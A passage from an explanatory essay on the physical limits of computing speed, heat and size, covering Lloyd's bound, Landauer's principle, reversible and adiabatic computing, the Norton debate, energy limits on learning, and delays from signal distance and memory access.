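| Hot light in one liter | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>34</sup> |

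It is doubtful whether anyone could use a black hole as a computer. The programmer would have to encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation the hole gives off as it evaporates. This requires the information to survive, as some work in string theory suggests it does, but nobody has observed this. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds, after some 10<sup>32</sup> operations. A formula in Reilly and Lloyd (2025), *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, gives about 8 × 10<sup>-17</sup> seconds. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the hole can radiate.

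Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how to program a black hole and read out the result. Over its lifetime, the hole performs vastly more operations than it has bits, so even rare errors would fill its memory. They estimate that a one-kilogram hole could tolerate only about one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Decoding the hole's radiation could also be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

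### From the bound to a working machine

Nearly all of a computer's energy is in the mass of its atoms, and releasing it would destroy the computer. Lloyd therefore also made an estimate for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could change about 10<sup>15</sup> times per second, for a total of 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below his limit for a computer that uses all its energy. The lower figure is more relevant to anything that has to remain solid, though it too assumes perfect control of every nucleus. Reading the memory would also be slow. At 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, reading just 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another would take thousands of years.

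Present chips are also slow for the energy they do put into computing. Reilly and Lloyd give about 10<sup>-16</sup> joules for one operation of a modern transistor. With that much energy, the Margolus–Levitin theorem would allow a flip in 1.7 × 10<sup>-18</sup> seconds. The clock cycle of an H100 chip is more than 300 million times as long. One reason is that a conventional computer uses a great many electrons to represent one bit. This redundancy makes chips reliable and possible to manufacture.

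Error correction also limits speed at the extremes, because a computer that corrects its errors has to erase the information about what went wrong, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated how fast the ultimate laptop could radiate erroneous bits through its surface, and found that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would need 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the power output of the Sun, and would replace its entire energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit.

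The theorem also applies to changes of state that accomplish nothing. The fastest possible system only alternates between two states, which is very little computation. Lloyd gives the example of a collision between two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator, which amounts to about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits in 10<sup>-25</sup> seconds. Physicists can learn about nuclear matter from the collision, but it can't be used for ordinary computing tasks such as word processing.

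Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, found that a machine that can run any program could, at least in theory, match the way such bounds grow with energy. In Woods's models, the rate of operations rises almost in proportion to the power supply if the part that triggers the operations is in a suitable quantum state. With classical control, the rate rises only as the square root of the power, so a hundred times the power makes the computer ten times as fast. These results describe scaling and do not establish how close a programmable machine could get to Lloyd's figure.

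### Jordan's challenge

Lloyd's calculation assumes that a computation of a million steps passes through about a million distinguishable states. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that can carry out a computation without passing through that many.

The design adapts an idea from the physicist Richard Feynman. Besides its working qubits (quantum bits), the computer has a counter for the operations it has applied. The counter's state is a wave spread over many numbers. The wave moves toward higher numbers as a particle would move along a track, and each operation takes effect as the wave passes the corresponding number.

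For a calculation of G operations, Jordan makes the wave about G numbers wide and adds at least G idle operations at each end of the track. The wave starts in the first idle stretch, before any real operation has happened, and finishes in the last one, after all of them have. Because the wave is so broad, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier, and it passes through only about three orthogonal states on the whole journey, however large G is. The operations happen in a definite order, although the time of each is very uncertain. In a worked example that allows for the wave's spreading, the computer finishes with the right output at least 88% of the time.

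As a result, the number of operations per second for a given energy grows in proportion to G, with no upper bound. The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, since the computer takes as long as the theorem requires to reach each orthogonal state, but the theorem does not imply that every useful operation needs a new orthogonal state. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) makes a related argument with a single qubit whose states overlap, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine computing speed.

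A later theorem helps to explain why partial changes can take so little time. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) gives a minimum time for the average result of a measurement to change by a given amount. At a fixed average energy, this minimum shrinks with the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large can take one hundredth of the time.

Jordan doubts that the universe permits unlimited computing speed. If the forces between qubits have a fixed strength, the design achieves more speed per unit of energy in longer computations, but it does not run faster. Increasing its speed indefinitely at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces, and no one knows whether another design could avoid this. A limit on the strength of interactions might therefore restore a limit on speed. The speed of light, combined with a limit on how densely qubits can be packed,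 might also do so. For example, if neighboring qubits are a tenth of a nanometer apart, an operation on two of them takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds. It is also unknown whether the design could be made to tolerate noise.

A partial answer came from Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*. Riedinger considers a self-contained quantum computer, including its control equipment and its battery, that looks for one correct item among 2<sup>n</sup>. To find it with certainty, the work W that the battery must supply and the running time t have to satisfy approximately

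W × t ≥ 2<sup>n/2</sup>ħ

so harder searches do need more energy or more time. This is compatible with Jordan's result. Riedinger's bound depends on the highest energy that occurs in the computer's state, while Jordan's argument concerns the average and the spread.

Riedinger derives a bound only for search and leaves other algorithms to future work, so Jordan's objection still applies to computation in general. I would keep Lloyd's figure despite this objection, but it limits complete bit flips per second and may not limit every kind of useful operation.

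The theorem also assumes that the forces acting on the system do not change with time, as *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) notes. But many quantum computers work by applying changing pulses from outside, and a calculation that leaves out the equipment producing the pulses can underestimate the energy involved.

### Fewer steps

Quantum computers are better known for needing fewer steps to solve some problems. An ordinary computer may need 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to find a 128-bit secret key by trying every possibility. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs about 2<sup>64</sup> steps. At a billion sequential steps per second, the first search would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years and the second about 600 years.

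Both computers in this example take the same number of steps per second, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to both. The reduction in steps depends on the problem, and Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that quantum computers are no faster at sorting. Where fewer steps are needed, the speedup can still be greater than any likely improvement in hardware would give, so a limit on steps per second is not a limit on how quickly a machine can solve a problem.

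### How loose the limits are

Markov's paper, a review of limits on computing from manufacturing to mathematics, finds the limits derived from energy and basic physics too loose to obstruct practical computers. Industry forecasts at the time gave Moore's law another 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons. Lloyd had calculated that it would need 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop, and called such an extrapolation highly unlikely. (Markov gives Lloyd's figure as 150 years. For a limit this remote, the difference is unimportant.)

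Limits that combine time with space are tighter. Markov singles out Fisher's 1988 result on computers whose parts fill three-dimensional space and exchange signals at a finite speed. Such a computer cannot reduce a calculation of T sequential steps to fewer than roughly the fourth root of T steps, however many processors it has. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of a trillion sequential steps would still take about a thousand steps.

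Markov also warns that engineers sometimes get around limits that look fundamental. The standard formula for lens resolution implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers cannot print features much smaller than 70 nanometers. Chipmakers still used that light to print smaller features for several generations of chips, by distorting the printing masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The formula was correct but did not account for this technique. Jordan similarly shows that a theorem does not imply the conclusion people drew from it.

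How far is present hardware from Lloyd's figure? Assume that a kilogram of hardware delivers the performance of one NVIDIA Rubin processor, 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second for 4-bit numbers, and that each FLOP involves a thousand bit flips, which is probably generous for such short numbers. The kilogram then performs 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> bit flips per second, and

(5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>)/(3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>31</sup>

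The gap is about 31 orders of magnitude. An error of a factor of ten in either assumption would move it by only one.

If performance per kilogram rose by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for better hardware, closing the gap of 31 orders of magnitude would take about 176 years. There is no reason to expect the trend to last that long. About ten of those orders of magnitude are available only to a machine that turns its own matter into energy, which leaves a gap of about 20 for ordinary matter, and heat could stop progress long before that gap closed. A kilogram that performed 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second at room temperature, and erased one bit in each, would give off at least 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

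## The minimum heat cost of computation and ways around it

A kilogram of matter that erased 10<sup>40</sup> bits per second would give off an impossible amount of heat, but a computer does not have to erase a bit at every step. The physicist Rolf Landauer explained why erasing in particular produces heat in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961).

A particle that can sit in either of two hollows with a hump between them can store a bit, with the left hollow standing for 0 and the right one for 1. Resetting the bit to 1 means leaving the particle on the right, wherever it started. Someone who knows that it is on the left can push it over the hump, slow it on the way down and recover all the energy of the push. If it is already on the right, there is nothing to do. But a computer resets its bits without checking them first, so it needs a single routine that works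 in both cases. Without friction no such routine exists, because the laws of mechanics also hold for the same motion run backward, and the routine run backward would have to take a particle from one starting point to two different places.

The size of the loss comes from counting states. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has twice as many physical states open to it as a bit that is certainly 1, so a reset halves the number. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. Halving W lowers the entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T they do so by absorbing heat of at least

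Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.1 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

### Which operations erase information

Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because applying it again restores the input. AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so a gate that keeps only the output loses information. With random inputs the loss averages 1.19 bits, and the minimum heat is 0.82 kT. (Landauer's worked example loses the same amount of information. The paper gives its heat as 1.18 kT, apparently by leaving out a factor of ln 2.)

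Copying a bit into blank memory loses no information, and neither does removing one of two identical copies if the machine uses the remaining copy to do it. Overwriting unknown data does lose information. If the data are partly predictable, a reset routine designed for them can give off less than kT ln 2 of heat per bit. If every bit is already known to be 1, resetting them all to 1 need not give off any heat.

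### The energy that holds a bit and the energy that becomes heat

In the 1950s it seemed natural that every logic step must give off about kT of heat. Thermal noise would drown out a weaker signal, so each step had to involve at least that much energy. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that people had casually assumed a machine must lose the energy associated with a bit.

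The energy that holds a bit in one state is the height of the barrier between its two states. The heat a device releases when it changes the bit depends on how it makes the change. The minimum is kT ln 2 if the change erases an unknown bit, and zero if the change can be undone.

A reliable bit needs a barrier of many kT because thermal motion keeps pushing the particle against it. In Landauer's model, the particle escapes at a rate ν exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier height and ν is how often the particle runs up against it. If ν is 10<sup>12</sup> per second, a bit lasts on average about 11 seconds behind a barrier of 30 kT and more than three million years behind one of 60 kT. In a memory with a billion bits behind 60 kT barriers, one would still flip by accident about every 32 hours. A barrier of 60 kT is 87 times the Landauer limit.

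Ordinary chips represent a bit by the charge on a small capacitor, and all the energy used to charge it becomes heat. To charge a capacitance C, a chip connects it to a supply at a fixed voltage V. The supply delivers energy CV². Half of this is stored on the capacitor, and the resistance of the transistor and wires turns the other half into heat. When the chip later connects the capacitor to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

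Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, expect the energy of a typical logic signal in CMOS, the standard transistor technology, to stop falling around 2030 at about 2 × 10<sup>-16</sup> joules, some 70,000 times the Landauer limit. Part of this energy is needed for transistors to switch firmly on and off despite thermal noise, and much of the rest goes into charging wires and other parts of the circuit. They stress that noise sets a minimum for the signal's energy but does not fundamentally require that energy to be turned into heat.

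### Erasing quickly costs more

Only an infinitely slow erasure can reach kT ln 2. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the extra cost for a particle that moves through a medium with friction. Suppose that whoever runs the erasure can reshape the hollows and the hump at will, and let τ be the time the erasure takes. The least work W then satisfies

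ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position and D is its diffusion constant, so Var(x)/D is roughly the time the particle takes to wander across the device. An erasure that takes 100 times this long dissipates at most 0.02 kT more heat than the Landauer limit, while one that takes a hundredth of this time dissipates between 50 and 200 kT more.

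The extra work is inversely proportional to τ because friction increases with speed. Dragging the particle the same distance in half the time takes twice the work. The bounds differ by a factor of four because a fast erasure can stop once the particle crosses the boundary between 0 and 1, after about half the usual distance. The early erasure experiments used three to six times the minimum extra work.

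A more mobile particle reduces the extra heat, so this formula sets no universal top speed. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single electron-like particle, strongly coupled to its surroundings. Their results suggest that erasure takes at least about ħ/kT, or 25 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond) at room temperature. A clock cycle of an H100 chip is about 22,000 times as long, so chips could run much faster before reaching this limit. In quantum systems, superpositions of different energies can push the heat above the classical minimum, according to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

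Slowing down does not reduce the heat in every device. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat rises in proportion to the duration of the erasure. This is probably because these cells draw current just to hold their data, and they draw it for longer when the erasure is slower.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer saw that a machine could avoid erasing by saving everything it would otherwise throw away. For example, a gate with three bits p, q and r can flip r whenever p and q are both 1, and leave p and q unchanged. If r starts at 0, it becomes p AND q, and using the gate again returns r to 0. But every such gate needs a fresh 0 and leaves an extra bit behind. Landauer concluded that saving these extra bits only postponed the heat, because a useful computer would eventually fill up with them and have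 to erase them.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to get rid of the leftovers without erasing them:

1. Run the calculation forward and record at each step whatever is needed to undo it.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backward. Each step uses up its own record, and at the end the machine has returned to its starting state.

The machine is left with the input and the answer, and all its other memory is blank again. It must keep the input unless the input can be worked out from the answer. Reusing the memory that holds the input and answer still requires erasing them, but the number of erasures now depends on their length. A calculation with a trillion steps and a total of a million bits of input and output needs a million erasures instead of perhaps a trillion.

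The construction takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation and needs memory for one record per step. Bennett reduced the memory by dividing the calculation into segments. The machine runs each segment forward and backward before starting the next, and keeps only a snapshot of its working memory. At the end it removes the snapshots by running the whole sequence in reverse. For a calculation of a trillion steps that uses a million units of working memory, a thousand segments is the best choice.

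| Method | Steps | Temporary storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with erasure | 10<sup>12</sup> | none |
| Forward, copy, backward | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| The same in a thousand segments | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

Bennett suggested that nesting segments within segments could reduce the storage much further, so that it grew only as the logarithm of the number of steps, but the running time might then grow as the square of the number of steps.

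To be efficient, a computer that erases no information must also move from step to step without wasting energy. Bennett imagined a computer made of molecules, in which thermal motion drives the calculation both forward and backward. With no push in either direction, the computer wanders at random and needs about n² moves to get through n steps. If it loses a small amount of energy ε at each step, it drifts forward at fε/kT steps per second, where f is its top speed. For example, if it loses a hundredth of kT per step, it runs at a hundredth of its top speed.

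In living cells, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA similarly performs a logically reversible operation, and it would run backward with the right concentrations of chemicals. Bennett estimated that the genetic machinery loses about 5 to 50 kT per step. This is well above the theoretical minimum, presumably because cells need to work fast.

### Charging a capacitor slowly

Chips can get back most of the energy of a bit by a method called adiabatic charging. Instead of connecting the capacitor to a fixed voltage, the circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t. A steady current CV/t then flows through the resistance R, and the heat is the square of the current times R times t:

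loss = (RC/t)CV²

RC is the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. If the ramp lasts 100 times as long, the loss is 0.01CV², one-fiftieth of the usual 0.5CV². Lowering the voltage at the same slow rate returns the charge to the supply.

The power supply must be able to recover and reuse the charge, which a resonant circuit can do by passing energy back and forth. The one that Frank and Edwards describe lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle in simulations with a simple load. The logic also has to be reversible, because to discharge a capacitor gently, the circuit needs another signal that shows whether the capacitor holds a 0 or a 1. If the circuit has discarded that information, it can only discharge the capacitor abruptly.

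Transistors also leak a little current when they are off, and a slower cycle gives them more time to leak. If a cycle takes time t, the switching loss per operation falls as 1/t while the leakage loss grows as t, so their sum is smallest when the two are equal. Slowing down further increases the total loss. This minimum comes from the transistor, and better devices could lower it.

Because the loss per operation is proportional to speed, the power a gate uses for switching rises as the square of its speed. With a fixed supply of power, a designer can therefore run four times as many gates at half the speed and get twice as many operations per second. Cutting the heat per operation by a factor of a thousand requires running each gate a thousand times slower, so the machine needs a thousand times as many gates to maintain its throughput.

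Reversible machines can have very high throughput for a given power but low serial speed, so they are best suited to work that splits into many parallel parts. In an intelligence explosion, low heat would make it easier to run more artificial researchers than to make each one faster.

Frank and Edwards have made preliminary estimates of the gain from adiabatic switching for transistors on the industry's roadmap. At standard voltages, it gave up to 21 times the throughput of conventional switching for the same power, and with the best voltage, up to 104 times. These gains appear only at low power, because at higher power the gates have to switch faster and lose more of the advantage. The 21-fold gain is for 0.18 watts per square centimeter of chip, a few hundred times less than an H100 gives off.

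### Cooling the computer

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, it is 75 times lower than at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator has to carry the heat away, and even an ideal one needs 74 joules of work to move one joule from 4 kelvin to room temperature. The room receives 75 joules, which exactly cancels the saving. Real refrigerators need more work, so for ordinary computing at the Landauer limit, refrigeration increases the total energy used.

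Cooling can still help a machine whose losses have other causes. Transistors leak much less when cold, so Frank and Edwards suggest running adiabatic circuits at about 4 kelvin. The refrigerator has to remove only the heat the circuit releases, not the energy it recovers. With an ideal refrigerator, the arrangement saves power if cooling reduces the losses by more than a factor of 75. Low temperature may also reduce the top speed, because the shortest erasure time suggested by Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet would rise from 25 femtoseconds at room temperature to about 1,900 at 4 kelvin.

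A computer in deep space could release its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin without a refrigerator. It would need an enormous surface to do so, because a surface at 3 kelvin radiates only a hundred-millionth as much heat as one of the same area at 300 kelvin.

### The dispute over Landauer's principle

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton have criticized this line of argument since the 1990s. Their criticism concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules to defeat the second law of thermodynamics. Many physicists hold that the demon fails because it must erase its memory. Earman and Norton replied that if this explanation assumes the second law, it adds no new principle, and if it does not, it needs independent support that nobody has given. Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, reports that Bennett accepted the first option in 2003 but defended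 Landauer's principle as a useful lesson, because it corrects the belief that every step of information processing releases about kT of heat.

Bennett's answer is good enough for setting a limit on computers, because a consequence of the second law constrains what engineers can build even if it is not a new principle.

Norton's next objection is that the entropy formula of statistical physics applies only to a system that moves among its states. A stored bit stays in one state, and the probability that it is a 0 or a 1 only expresses someone's ignorance, so Norton denies that this probability has a thermodynamic entropy. James Ladyman and colleagues answered an earlier version of the criticism with a new proof, which uses a cycle of physical operations to show that erasing a bit with less heat than the limit would make it possible to break the second law. Norton called the proof unsound,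 and *Going Round in Circles*, a review of the exchange, describes a defense of it.

Despite the disagreement, Norton's own analysis also gives a minimum entropy increase for an erasure that works the same way for both values. If the memory cell's two states have equal phase-space volume, this minimum is k ln 2, whatever the probabilities of 0 and 1. Norton and Landauer differ over predictable data, for which Landauer would allow a reset designed for the data to produce less entropy.

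Norton's most important objection, in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013), is to reversible computing. He argues that a molecular process with no net push is as likely to jump back to its start as to stay at its end. Favoring the end by 20 to 1 requires creating 3k of entropy, more than four times the Landauer amount, and better odds require more. Cooling does not help, because the entropy required is the same at every temperature. If Norton is right, each separate step of a molecular computer dissipates several kT of energy even if it erases nothing. Landauer had claimed the opposite in *Information is Physical* (1991), that no step necessarily dissipates energy.

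Bennett's molecular computer avoids most of this heat because it does not secure each step separately. It can slip backward many times as long as it finishes. By Bennett's formula, a machine that dissipates 0.01 kT at each of a thousand steps, and another 5.7 kT to hold it in its end state, has about a 95% chance of being found there. The total is about 16 kT. Erasing a bit at each step would dissipate at least 693 kT, and securing each step with Norton's 20-to-1 odds would dissipate 3,000 kT.

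Norton replies that such a computer turns the whole calculation into one long, slow step, and that its wandering creates entropy even where it releases no heat. Both points seem right, but neither shows that every logical operation must dissipate several kT. The objection shows that a reversible machine needs some dissipation to finish reliably, and more if each small step must finish on time. It gives no reason to think ordinary computers could go below the Landauer limit, since the dissipation Norton describes is above that limit.

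### Attempts at a limit for learning and intelligence

None of these results says how much heat a given amount of intelligence requires. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to supply the missing link. Perrier measures intelligence I by a weighted score on a set of tasks, and assumes that the score is at most proportional to N, the number of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ αN. Each such operation releases at least kT ln 2. For a system that runs for a time τ, it follows that

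power/I ≥ kT ln 2/(ατ)

The result depends on α, the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. Perrier gives no value for α, but justifies assuming such a limit by arguing that planning requires an agent to merge possible futures and overwrite memories. However, Bennett's construction can run the same planning program, with the same answers and score, while erasing far fewer bits. Perrier acknowledges that the link between irreversibility and intelligence is an assumption and that it is unclear how far it generalizes.

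In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) derive a limit on learning instead. They count the bits that a learner's memory gains about a chosen feature of its environment. By an earlier theorem, the entropy that a physical learner produces limits the information it can take in from its data. The same limit applies to what it learns about the environment, because it can't gain more information about the environment than the data contain. If the learner also works in a closed cycle, reusing its memory with no net change in its own entropy, it can gain at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat. At room temperature this is 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule, the same as the maximum number of erasures per joule.

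The closed cycle is essential because, as Takahashi and Hayashi show, a learner with a supply of blank memory can copy n bits about the world reversibly, with as little heat as one likes. The missing energy is used to prepare the blank memory. Anyone who quotes a figure in bits per joule therefore has to say whether it includes that energy, and must also choose which feature of the environment counts, how finely to measure it, how long the episode lasts and what energy to include. Takahashi and Hayashi propose a second measure, the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about per joule, which requires similar choices.

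The worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test text and the smaller one 3.44, so the larger one saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which gives a saving of 0.1 bits per extra joule. This is 21 orders of magnitude below the limit, but the figure depends on the length of the test, which is a free choice. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would save 100 bits per extra joule. The example also measures compression of text, while the theorem concerns knowledge of the environment, so the gap between the result and the limit doesn't measure how much better learning machines could become.

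Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, models the minimum energy needed to give a machine reusable knowledge about a class of problems. In the model, each doubling of speed from such knowledge requires at least one bit of it, up to an additive constant. Installing a bit that the training data or the design did not already supply releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Perrier's example is a class of logic puzzles that each have 100 yes-or-no variables and share the same 1,024 solutions. Trying every combination would take about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules on hardware that uses a billion times the Landauer limit. A solver that has the pattern of the solutions built in needs about 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> joules. If the training data contain five sample solutions, about 600 bits of information about the pattern are missing, and installing them takes at least 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> joules.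 With eleven suitable samples, the data determine the whole pattern, and this minimum falls to zero.

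## How distance, memory access and cooling limit a fast computer

A fast computer also has to send signals between its parts, and no signal travels faster than light. Light crosses 15 centimeters, about the length of a human brain, in half a nanosecond. A nerve signal moving at 10 meters per second takes 15 milliseconds, 30 million times as long. By this limit alone, a brain-sized machine could run tens of millions of times faster than a brain. This figure is rough, since the fastest nerve fibers carry signals about ten times as fast and signals in a chip can be ten times slower than light. With both corrections, the ratio falls to 300,000.

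Signal delays that a person would hardly notice are long for a fast mind. Light takes 0.067 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometers to the far side of the Earth. A mind running a million times faster than a person would experience that as about 18 hours, and would wait a day and a half for a reply. Such a mind, if split between Spain and New Zealand, would work more like two people exchanging letters than like a single mind.

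### Size against speed

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physics of very large computers, expressed the conflict between size and speed as a ratio:

S = length/(signal speed × cycle time)

S is the number of working cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. It is about 1 for a human brain, which is 0.1 meters long, carries signals at 100 meters per second and has a cycle of one millisecond. For a 1999 chip, S was between 0.001 and 0.01, so communication between its parts caused little delay. Faster clocks have since removed this advantage. Markov notes that at 5 gigahertz even light covers only about the width of a chip in one cycle, and real signals are slower.

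A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. From this, Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometers wide, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays slowed it down. The limit shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 30 meters for a mind a million times faster than ours and 3 centimeters for one a billion times faster.

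Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* starts from the computer's size instead. If a signal has to cross a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometers in every cycle, the computer can complete only 25 cycles per second.

These limits apply to a system whose parts must all stay in step. The brain avoids some delays by dividing up the work. Fast local systems handle most of perception and movement, and slower systems built from many of them step in when needed. Sandberg conjectured that a much larger mind could add more levels, each slower than the one below, and still be one mind at the top. The outside world might seem frozen to each member of a civilization of fast minds, yet move at a comfortable pace for the civilization as a whole. The large system would still be slow, even though its small parts were fast.

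### The distance to memory

Memory takes up space, so a larger memory is on average farther away. Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, worked out the geometry. If N units each fill one unit of volume, the most compact arrangement is a sphere of radius

R = (3N/4π)<sup>1/3</sup>

Wherever the processor is, some units are at least a distance R away, and at most an eighth of them are within R/2. The time to reach a typical unit therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of N. On a flat surface, the most compact arrangement is a disc of radius (N/π)<sup>1/2</sup>, so the time grows as the square root of N.

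If each bit of memory fills a cube 10 nanometers wide and the processor is at the center, light takes the following times to travel to the edge of the memory and back.

| Memory | Sphere | Flat disc |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> bits | 0.004 nanoseconds | 1.2 nanoseconds |
| 10<sup>18</sup> bits | 0.04 nanoseconds | 38 nanoseconds |
| 10<sup>21</sup> bits | 0.4 nanoseconds | 1,200 nanoseconds |

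Reaching a thousand times as much memory takes ten times as long if the memory fills a sphere and 32 times as long if it covers a disc. Real memories are slower because their circuits add delays.

Computers reduce the wait for data by keeping the data they use most in small, fast memories next to the processor. Even so, Vitanyi (1986), in *Nonsequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, observed that most computations spend far more time fetching data than operating on them. The rate at which memory delivers data has also fallen behind the speed of arithmetic. By the figures in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, an H100 chip can perform about 600 FLOP at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Unless a program uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it, most of the chip's arithmetic units sit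 idle.

The same geometry limits the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the computation in today's AI models. A matrix with n rows and n columns has n² entries, and the width of the volume they fill grows as n<sup>2/3</sup>. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) shows that the time needed to multiply two such matrices grows at least that fast, and at least as fast as n on a flat chip, however many processors share the work. With a thousand times as many rows and columns, multiplying them takes at least 100 times as long in three dimensions and at least 1,000 times as long on a flat chip. The design that achieves the three-dimensional rate is too slow at realistic sizes, so it is not yet a practical way to build chips.

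Vitanyi used the argument to show that distance limits how much parallel computing can speed up a search. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2<sup>n</sup> possible solutions, and 2<sup>n</sup> processors could check them all at once if signals took no time to travel. But for 300 choices, processors of one cubic micrometer each would fill a sphere with a radius of 83 million light-years, and an answer from the edge would take at least 83 million years to reach the center.

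### Steps that have to wait for each other

Extra processors help only with work that they can do at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. If a share α of a task can run in parallel and the rest has to run one step after another, N processors speed up the task by a factor of

1/((1 − α) + α/N)

If 99% of a task can run in parallel, 100 processors make it about 50 times as fast and 1,000 make it about 91 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast, because the remaining 1% still takes the same time. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) gives this maximum as 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of the work that runs in parallel, and applies it to the largest machines of the time.

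The usual reply is Gustafson's law. People with bigger computers tend to take on bigger problems, in which the serial share is often smaller, so the extra processors still do useful work. This is a good defense of supercomputers, but it doesn't help a mind finish a fixed chain of reasoning sooner. Markov adds that Fisher's limit on parallel machines in ordinary space undermines the law's assumption that N processors give an N-fold speedup.

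Distance increases the serial share. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) points out that processors in a bigger computer wait longer for each signal and do no useful work in the meantime. The effect depends on the task. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) models a supercomputer as a uniform material that computes everywhere. It finds that the speed of light would soon limit conjugate gradients and the fast Fourier transform, even on machines orders of magnitude denser than today's. Both are standard methods in scientific computing that need frequent communication across the whole machine.

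### Getting the heat out

Packing the parts closer together shortens the delays but makes the machine harder to cool. A computer produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. If it becomes twice as wide, it gives off eight times as much heat and has only four times as much surface. Take a sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic meter and radiates into empty space at temperature T. The heat it produces equals the heat it radiates when

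(4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT<sup>4</sup>, or R = 3σT<sup>4</sup>/P

where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in standard units. Sandberg used this formula to find the largest possible radius, assuming that heat moves easily through the interior. The table applies it to the power density of a brain and to a round figure for a processor chip, 100 watts per cubic centimeter.

| Highest temperature | Radius at a brain's power density | Radius at a chip's power density |
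|---|---|---|
| 310 K (body temperature) | 11 centimeters | 0.016 millimeters |
| 1,000 K | 12 meters | 1.7 millimeters |
| 3,600 K (molecular matter melts) | 2 kilometers | 29 centimeters |

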